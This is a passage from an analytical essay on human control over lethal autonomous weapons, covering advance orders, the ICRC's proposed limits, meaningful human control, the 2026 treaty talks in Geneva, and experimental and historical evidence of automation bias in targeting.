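Annett and Giordano do not test the model, and they use *S*(*f*) inconsistently, for the machine's resulting behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram. A more serious problem is that how fast something changes is a poor guide to how binding it is. A moving ambulance changes position every second, but the duty to spare it should stay constant. Annett and Giordano are also adding fuzzy logic, a mathematics of degrees, so that control can shift gradually between person and machine. Degrees suit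 a question like how boldly to scout, but they are a poor fit for a 300-metre line, which an aircraft is either allowed to fire across or not.

A defender of this view could keep the weights for matters of degree and use fixed constraints, which Annett and Giordano do mention, for everything forbidden. But most of the protection would then come from the constraints, and somebody would still have to write them in a form the software could apply, which is itself a large problem.

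Their most useful point is that responsibility should extend to the design that produces the decisions. If authority lies in how people configure the system, then configuring it is an act of command. A commander who can't read the weights, or who accepts a contractor's default settings, has therefore given part of the order without knowing what it was.

### What American doctrine foresees

American targeting doctrine now describes a future in which machines start an attack while people monitor them. The Pentagon approved the revised edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know of it mainly through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The latest public edition dates from 2018. According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may even require "completely autonomous systems",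 which would take people out of the loop altogether.

The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that automation doesn't replace human thinking. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. They can set priorities and effects before launch, much as Devitt proposes. Timing is harder to set in advance, because a system that initiates an attack also selects the moment unless the order has fixed the conditions for firing.

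The Pentagon official who assured Bloomberg that a human is in the loop for critical decisions also said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the new chapter, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes the future. The official did not specify which decisions count as critical or promise that the practice will last.

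The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the U.S. Air Force's targeting manual now includes 50 revised definitions from joint doctrine, along with new requirements on reducing civilian harm. The newsletter doesn't identify which edition of joint doctrine the definitions came from.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) saw a danger in rushing the update of the directive on autonomous weapons. A week after the president ordered the update, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Shorter testing would especially weaken the case for advance orders. An operator supervising a weapon may catch a fault that the testers missed, but when the weapon acts alone on instructions from the night before, testing is a large part of the control anyone has over it.

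On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a Pentagon organisation that would field such machines in large numbers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and have set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for guidance to the services on careers in robotics. Those careers could in principle produce the specialist commanders Devitt has in mind, who enjoy detail and can reason patiently about situations that haven't happened yet. The mission statement Vincent quotes covers building and sustaining affordable unmanned forces quickly, but doesn't mention human judgement.

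The Pentagon's argument based on its adversaries' progress applies above all to China, whose stated position is unclear. Beijing publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria it attached technologically and logically implausible. If no real weapon could meet those criteria, the ban would not prohibit any.

### How far a machine resembles a subordinate

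Human subordinates bring shared training and culture to an order. Defenders of advance orders can partly answer the objection that machines lack this background. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines constraints and preferences modelled on the legal, ethical and doctrinal considerations that guide a commander, and have people train extensively with them. That training should teach a commander how a machine behaves in situations they have rehearsed together. Moltke, however, wanted officers whose reactions he could predict even in situations nobody had rehearsed.

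Familiarity can also mislead. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers take this for affection, but the cause is a quirk in its reward function that makes it favour familiar data. A commander who made the same mistake would predict its behaviour wrongly. Copies of one program also make the same errors. Twelve aircraft with identical software could all mistake an ambulance for a truck, whereas one of twelve lieutenants watching the road might recognise it.

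Subordinates also ask questions. Defenders have a good answer to this for the period before launch, possibly better than the one armies have for people. Sherman's letter showed Grant that Sherman could restate the aim. Devitt would have the machine act on the order in simulation, which shows the commander what it will do as well as what it can repeat. The answer is weaker after launch. The vehicle in the story consulted the commander because the order contained a figure of 5 per cent that triggered the consultation. The bridge order contains no such trigger for ambulances in the column, but a lieutenant with a dead radio would still recognise that there was something to ask, and would hesitate.

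Designers can program the aircraft to hold fire whenever its software has low confidence in a label. This helps only if the software's confidence is low when its labels are unreliable. Devitt describes a sensor that gives 95 per cent confidence that a cardboard cut-out is an enemy truck, and notes that getting a system to detect its own unreliability may be intractable.

Soldiers are expected to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and the defenders' answer is weakest on this point. Designers can build in some refusals, such as a boundary around a hospital that nobody in the field can switch off. But these cover only wrongs that someone defined in advance, so they miss a school that filled with evacuees an hour ago, or an order that was lawful at midnight but became unlawful when the crews in the column climbed out with their hands up. Devitt treats a machine's inability to depart from what its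 directive authorises as an advantage. It is one when the directive is sound, but when the directive is unlawful, it removes a check that human subordinates provide.

Finally, a court can punish a soldier but not a machine. Defenders answer that it can punish the person who gave the order instead. Devitt insists on a named human for this reason, and she contrasts war with Australian proposals for self-driving cars, which would make the software company liable while the automated driver is in charge. Whether criminal law would reach a commander who signed in good faith is a separate question. Losing the deterrent may matter less than it first appears, since the threat of prison restrains soldiers who are angry, frightened or greedy, and a machine is none of these. But the same threat makes a subordinate question a doubtful order. If the aircraft can't do that, the commander must question the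 order when signing the directive, before anyone has seen a column on the road.

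## The view that people must keep control over each attack

On the third view, a person should judge each attack on its own facts, close enough to the moment of firing that the facts still hold. Its supporters object to relying on advance orders because a commander who signs an order before anyone has seen a column on the road hasn't decided to attack that column. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the Geneva Conventions, defends a version of this view. So do many governments and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups.

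Their case begins with how the weapons work. Once activated, an autonomous weapon compares what its sensors pick up with a stored description of a target, its "target profile", and attacks when the two match. The person who activated it may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when or where, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews notes in an explainer on the 2026 treaty talks. Suppose the operator near the bridge releases the four armed aircraft at midnight to attack any armour on the road. The operator knows the profile and the stretch of road, but can't yet know whether the first match will come at one o'clock beside an empty field or at four beside a stalled bus full of townspeople.

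Like operators of autonomous weapons, gunners who shell a hillside often can't see who is there. But the gunners choose the place and time, and usually somebody has looked at the hillside not long before. An autonomous weapon that roams a wide area for hours weakens that connection between a person's judgement and a particular attack. Some who hold this view don't think a person must approve every shot. The ICRC, for example, would permit some autonomous weapons, provided that limits on their use ensure the operator knows enough to judge the attack.

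### The limits that the Red Cross proposes

In May 2021, the ICRC called on states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or limit, for example because the software keeps learning after launch. The second would cover weapons that target people directly. The ICRC repeated both demands in November 2026, as Anews reported.

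The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends the second ban mainly on legal grounds. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not seriously risk breaking the law, which protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A sensor may detect a human shape with a rifle but miss the raised hands. The ICRC also fears that armed groups and criminals would get hold of such weapons, and that police would use them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Its proposed wording would ban any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines defines those mines in almost the same words.

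For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would first restrict the targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank stays a military target all night, whereas a civilian bus carrying soldiers is a target only while it carries them, and it may be taking children to school by the time the weapon finds it. Under this rule the aircraft near the bridge could attack tanks but not a farm lorry that had delivered ammunition an hour earlier. The restriction protects well against changes in how a vehicle is used, but less well against mistaken identity. An ambulance that the software has labelled as an armoured car would still be in danger.

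The ICRC would also limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes. The first two limits give the operator a better idea of what the weapon will attack, without making it less autonomous. If 30 vehicles an hour use the road, an aircraft that is free to attack for six hours will compare about 180 vehicles with its profile, and nobody will have seen most of them when the operator activates the aircraft. An aircraft that is free to attack for ten minutes will compare about five. If it is also confined to a short stretch that an unarmed aircraft has just filmed, the operator may have seen all five.

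Another of the ICRC's limits is on the situations in which autonomous weapons may be used. States might, for example, allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This would often be workable at sea or in a desert, but it would probably rule out all autonomous attacks near the bridge, because the townspeople are on the move.

Finally, the ICRC wants effective human supervision, with a person able to step in and switch the weapon off in time. On a strict reading, the aircraft near the bridge would have to hold fire during the twelve minutes without a radio link. An enemy that learned of the rule would have good reason to jam the link. A defender of the rule would have to tell the commander to cover the bridge by other means as well, such as soldiers with anti-tank weapons, but a commander short of soldiers may be unable to do so.

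### When human control is meaningful

The British group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It spread quickly, partly because few people would oppose such control, but for years governments and campaigners used it without agreeing on what it meant. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, defined it precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

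Their first condition, "tracking", requires the behaviour of the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to test this is to change a reason and ask whether the behaviour would change too. The aircraft are holding the bridge so that townspeople can get out. If the last bus leaves at three in the morning, something should stop the aircraft from attacking at four. If the crews climb out and surrender, the aircraft should break off. If the behaviour would stay the same, the system is not tracking the reasons that justified the attack, even if it follows its instructions exactly.

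The second condition, "tracing", requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible. A commander who signs an order with no idea how the software tells an ambulance from a truck does not meet this condition, and neither does an engineer who knows the software thoroughly but has no idea that anyone will use it near an evacuation.

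Whether an attack meets these conditions does not depend strictly on whether a person is in or on the loop. An operator who approves a strike because the display has mislabelled an ambulance is in the loop, but the attack fails the tracking condition because it doesn't respond to the most important fact, which is what the target is. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without anyone's approval may satisfy both conditions if the crew understands it and switches it on only when nothing but missiles is likely to approach at that speed. People who think advance orders are enough can therefore accept the definition and say that a good order meets it, but they would have to show that the machine responds to reasons the order left out, such as the early departure of the last bus.

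The definition also leaves open the hard question of whose reasons count. The commander wants the armour stopped, the townspeople want the road open, and the law of war protects the ambulances whatever the commander wants. A weapon that perfectly tracked a ruthless commander's intentions would be under that commander's control, which is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to moral reasons rather than wishes. But designers then need to specify which moral reasons the machine should respond to, and people disagree about those far more than about what a target looks like.

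Campaigners put most weight on something like the tracing condition. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the March session of the treaty talks, the Stop Killer Robots coalition argued that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, and that a user's working understanding of the system is a key part of that control. Article 36 (2025) had earlier identified two major elements missing from the draft text. One was a clear duty on users to understand the system and its likely effects where they use it, and the other was serious treatment of weapons that target people.

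### The argument from human dignity

According to the argument from dignity, an autonomous weapon wrongs the people it selects to kill even if all of them are lawful targets. Better sensors could resolve many of the legal worries about these weapons, but not this objection. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, gave a well-known version of the argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He thought that a human being somewhere should decide to use lethal force and carry the moral weight of each death. A soldier can see an enemy as somebody with a life to lose, and may hold fire out of mercy when the law would permit the shot. Software that matches sensor data to a profile does neither, so on this argument it treats a person as an object.

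Diplomats and officials often state this view more briefly. Egypt's representative said in a 2023 debate that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In her 2025 speech *Preserving human control over the use of force*, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned of a world "in which machines can choose who lives and who dies".

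The main reply is that war already kills people in ways that show them no such regard. Gunners who fire a shell from twenty kilometres away never see the soldiers it kills and do not consider showing them mercy. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons pose no special threat to dignity if their effects are the same as those of other weapons. Most people on the road would presumably care more about surviving the night than about what kind of process had spared them. If autonomous aircraft killed fewer civilians than crewed ones, banning them for the sake of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths.

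Heyns's supporters can answer that dignity depends on how someone reached the decision and has little to do with what the victim sees or feels. The gun crew didn't know the soldiers on the hillside, but a person decided to shell that hillside at that hour. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument less absolute, because a person also decided to release the aircraft at midnight. The two decisions differ in how much the person knew about who would die. That is a matter of degree, and limits on time and area can change it. The dignity argument therefore counts heavily against an aircraft that searches for targets for six hours and much less against one released for ten minutes over a road that somebody has just examined.

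The ICRC's proposals also fit the dignity argument imperfectly. Under its proposed rules, an autonomous weapon could destroy a tank and kill the crew inside without anyone having weighed their deaths individually. The distinction between tanks and people on foot is hard to defend on grounds of dignity, but it makes good sense for preventing mistakes, since a tank can't easily be mistaken for a farmer and can't lose its military character by being wounded.

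### The experts' text of September 2026

Governments have discussed these questions for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts met formally for 30 days, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, to agree on the elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be binding. The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

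The group agreed for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon system is. The Greek site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported the definition as one or more weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final evening, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. Like the American definition, it apparently excludes weapons that can attack only a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers. Aircraft that can attack only the column the operator selected would again fall outside it, even if that column might include ambulances.

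The experts also agreed that compliance with the law of war requires "control and human judgment". The phrase can be read in more than one way. At a meeting the following week, Italy's delegate said that people may exercise this judgement and control directly or indirectly, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct control at every phase. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits a person had already authorised. A government that regards advance orders as sufficient control could therefore accept the text without changing its practice.

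When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, he or she said that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a system, so the new wording would ensure that the system "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. The change shows how far the text moved from what campaigners wanted. A commander could satisfy the new wording by using a weapon that someone could in principle understand, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a person who does understand it.

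The final version also no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it covers only the law of war instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement, a level of detail that the ICRC had asked states in August to keep. Human Rights Watch still considered the text good enough to start negotiating from, and Austria, which had wanted more, agreed.

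### American and Russian objections

Neither the United States nor Russia argues that machines should be free of human control. At the September meeting the Russian delegate called human control important for complying with the law of war and said that each state should decide what form that control takes. Russia holds that existing law already applies in full to these weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason to add preventive restrictions. The delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons have large advantages that can reduce harm in war, but offered no figures.

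The American delegate praised the experts' work on human judgement and asked for more time. The group hadn't agreed on how several existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, or on when a modified system needs a new legal review. The United States wanted states to share information about their practice voluntarily so that the rules would keep up with the technology. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States sought flexibility in the wording on human judgement.

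As with an American statute, it would be hard to fit one rule in a treaty to very different weapons, and a text drafted around today's machines might fit the next generation badly. If the main military powers refused to join, the treaty would bind mostly countries that don't build the weapons. South Korea, which was ready to accept the September text, stressed the importance of keeping all the major states in the process for a similar reason.

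Supporters of a treaty answer that national guidelines leave each government to judge its own conduct. Austria's delegate warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law, and said that another round of discussion without a goal would settle none of the open issues. The two countries asking for patience are also among those developing the weapons. This gives them an interest in delay that Panama doesn't have, though it doesn't make their legal argument wrong.

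### The October vote and the Review Conference

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A researcher at the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China keeps its position deliberately ambiguous and supports a binding instrument once "conditions have matured".

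The committee's first resolution on the subject passed in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States neither opposed it nor abstained. That resolution mostly expressed concern and asked for a report, so voting for it did not commit a state to a treaty. By 2026 the committee was calling for negotiations, and nearly as many states voted in favour.

The majority had much less influence in Geneva, where one objection is enough to block a decision. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the treaty's Review Conference of 16 to 20 November to open negotiations on rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. They failed, as Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes. The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with a new mandate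 for the experts, who will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

Each side got part of what it wanted. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text, while the ICRC and campaigners had wanted a binding one within a year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries supporting a treaty during the conference, up from the 76 that Human Rights Watch had reported in September. Before the conference, the coalition had named the General Assembly as another place to start negotiations. No single country could block them there,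 though the United States and Russia could still refuse to sign the result.

Without a treaty, some of the pressure for limits has come from a software supplier. The American firm Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press article published by Broadband Breakfast, describes the dispute as it stood on 6 June 2026. Anthropic's condition was much narrower than the ICRC's proposals, since it covered only one company's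 product and left the Pentagon free to buy a different model. But American policy allows autonomous weapons, so a contract permitting every lawful use would have included the use Anthropic wanted to exclude.

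## The view that the human mostly approves what the machine proposes

The other three views all rely on a person who is able and willing to refuse. That person questions the machine's predictions, checks an order before signing it, or judges each attack. The fourth view is that people in these positions will mostly accept what the software proposes, whatever the directive, contract or treaty requires. This is a prediction about behaviour, so experiments and accidents can provide evidence for or against it.

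This behaviour is called automation bias, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when the operator near the bridge approves a strike on a mislabelled ambulance. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an armoured car drives on to the bridge unlabelled and the operator does not respond. People can also reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes did this before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

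### The job that automation leaves

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic explanation of why watching a machine is hard in *Ironies of Automation*, which is about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate a process because they think people are slow and unreliable. They automate the parts they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up watching the machine and taking over when it fails. These tasks may be harder than the original job.

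Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and because a newcomer doesn't know how the situation developed. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who looks up when the software flags a column on the road has had no such preparation.

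Her third difficulty applies most directly to targeting. If a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, the person can't check the decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the designers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should settle which results are acceptable.

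The problem gets worse as the machine improves, because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to check its proposals. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

However, Bainbridge didn't think operators always defer. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual. Her half-hour limit also applies better to the hours of watching an empty road than to the few minutes when seven vehicles are on the screen and the operator has to act.

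### Minotaur teams

In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect armies to adopt minotaur teams, in which the machine leads, and they base this forecast partly on civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides what workers should collect and directs them to it, and the workers do the lifting. Trucking firms increasingly use software to choose routes and monitor drivers.

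Soldiers can end up obeying a machine without being ordered to. Suppose an infantry squad's headsets mark a figure in a window as a threat. The software draws on drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras, so it may well have more information than anyone in the squad. A soldier who ignores it puts friends at risk and will have to explain the decision if somebody dies. So a team that is a centaur on paper, with a person in the loop, can become a minotaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this has already happened with the Phalanx gun and with a related American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, which Scharre used as a model centaur.

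They don't count how often the crews of those guns overrule the software. They also present deference as more reasonable than the word "bias" suggests. If the machine is right more often than the soldier, deferring to it saves lives, so they think the moral case for minotaurs is strong. They raise the worry that a machine can't respect the people it sends to their deaths, but concede that human commanders, too, use soldiers as means to an end. They consider the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs overdrawn, since a squad that takes its goals from software may still answer to a human officer.

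### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow uninformed advice from a machine. Participants pretended to direct an armed drone. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.

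After participants answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible but able to process such images. It agreed with them at random, half the time. Participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the experimenters had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

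| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

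In the second experiment, people who had done clearly better than chance on their own did worse than chance after the robot contradicted them. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a machine gave its verdicts in a text box, and 67.9 per cent when a talking humanoid gave them. The participants' confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answers had rated their confidence at 66 per cent on average, and those who changed them at 49 per cent.

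Deferring to the robot was reasonable given that the participants thought it was better at the task, since someone who is half sure should listen to a better-informed partner. Their mistake was to believe in the robot's competence without evidence, and they couldn't discover it because nobody told them which answers were right. Soldiers may likewise not learn whether a strike on a distant building hit the right target. But the task did not resemble real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues stress, and no trained military personnel were tested. Participants were also less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian", so they kept some reluctance to kill despite the robot's advice.

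### Nine countries and West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn used a task that was easier to check. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

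Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The 16 per cent estimate is based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions on AI correctly. Changing an answer is also a loose measure of automation bias, because it includes people who took good advice and corrected a mistake.

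Kahn and colleagues fixed the second problem and, in May 2025, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are low partly because the AI's advice was right in many of the trials. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

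Even so, these rates are far below the ones Holbrook and colleagues found. The tasks probably explain much of the gap, because people seem to rely on the machine mostly when they can't check it. They can compare an aircraft's wing on the screen with the guide, but they can't look again at a symbol that flashed by a minute ago.

Both groups in the West Point comparison also rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which seems to count against the fourth view. But that figure may be much too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, and they report 516. Few, if any, of the trials in which cadet and machine agreed therefore appear to have been removed. If those trials are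 still in the count, many of the "rejections" were cases in which the cadet was already right and had nothing to change. The rates for following wrong advice would then be too low as well, although the cadets would probably still do better than the other group.

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The Air Force's DASH trials of the same year measured how fast teams produced options, not automation bias. Nobody has yet published a comparable test on serving officers who approve targets under pressure with a system they use every day.

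### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks approaching objects, labels them and can launch missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery then sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no valid reply. It looked to the battery's crew as if a missile was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. British investigators later concluded that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and had done too little to prepare them for false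 alarms. They also thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change.

On 2 April another Patriot unit took a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down over Iraq, killing the pilot.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the errors more likely to end in a launch. That practice matters more for the fourth view than the psychology of any one crew. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a person in the loop. But within that minute, the label and the missing radio reply both suggested a threat, and the crew had little else to go on, so even a crew with no automation bias might have fired.

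### Lavender and the twenty seconds

In April 2024, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups and potential bombing targets. Their sources were anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers described their check of each target as little more than making sure the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

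The army denied this. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the claim that officers checked each name in seconds was probably wrong. On their reading, the way the army used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders demanded before a strike. If so, somebody senior had decided how many mistakes to accept, and the officers weren't simply credulous. This moves the human judgement from the person checking the name to the person setting the threshold, much as the supporters of advance orders recommend, but it doesn't protect a man listed by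 mistake. The most useful evidence would be a record of how many recommendations the officers turned down and why, which neither the army nor its critics have published.

### Who takes the blame

After a bad strike near the bridge, the log would record that the operator approved it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied high-profile accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where responsibility falls on a person who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

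This view treats agency as spread across people and machines. No single person decided to destroy the ambulance. An engineer chose training images with few ambulances at night, a tester passed the software, a contractor set the threshold for a label, the commander wanted the bridge held before dawn, and the operator pressed a button after fifteen seconds. If any one of these had been missing, the strike might not have happened. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, the phrase "human in the loop" implies that a person's judgement can always override the machine, but shared control is more complicated in practice.

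Even if human approval stops few errors, as the fourth view holds, it can still do harm by determining who gets blamed. The engineer, the contractor and the commander then have less reason to fix what went wrong.

If agency is spread too thinly, everyone who contributed can say that the decisive part was someone else's. The contributions at the bridge weren't equal, and an investigator could rank them by asking who knew about the weakness with ambulances and who could easily have corrected it. That might well be the contractor or the commander. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to place responsibility on a person further up the chain of command.

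### Seven errors in a hundred

Suppose software recommends 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and human reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors. They stop three and let seven through. If they reject none of the good recommendations, they approve 97 targets, and the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 7.2 per cent. Someone who heard that a human had approved every strike would probably expect a much larger drop.

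The commander needs reviewers who can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and reviewers who are merely more suspicious don't necessarily help. If they still catch three errors but also reject one in ten of the 90 good recommendations, they approve 81 good targets and seven bad ones, and the share of bad ones rises to 8 per cent.

More accurate software can reduce the number of people killed by mistake even when human reviewers catch fewer of its errors. If only two recommendations in 100 are wrong and the reviewers, having learned to trust the software, catch neither, two errors get through instead of seven. Evidence that reviewers defer to the machine therefore doesn't by itself show that it should be withdrawn.

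Whether seven wrong targets in 100 is a lot depends on the number analysts would have chosen without the software. In the two experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants working alone were wrong in 28 and 35 per cent of cases. Those rates can't be assumed to hold for trained analysts, but they show that unaided people also err. Seven would be an improvement if analysts alone would have chosen 15 wrong targets, and much worse if they would have chosen four.

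The number of wrongly chosen targets matters as well as the error rate. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders used the Maven Smart System to get target information in minutes instead of hours or days, and that such software helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. If analysts working alone would have picked 100 targets with 15 errors, and software lets them approve 1,000 with an error rate of 7 per cent, the error rate falls by more than half but the number of wrongly chosen targets rises from 15 to 70.

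### Training, uncertainty, delay and second checks

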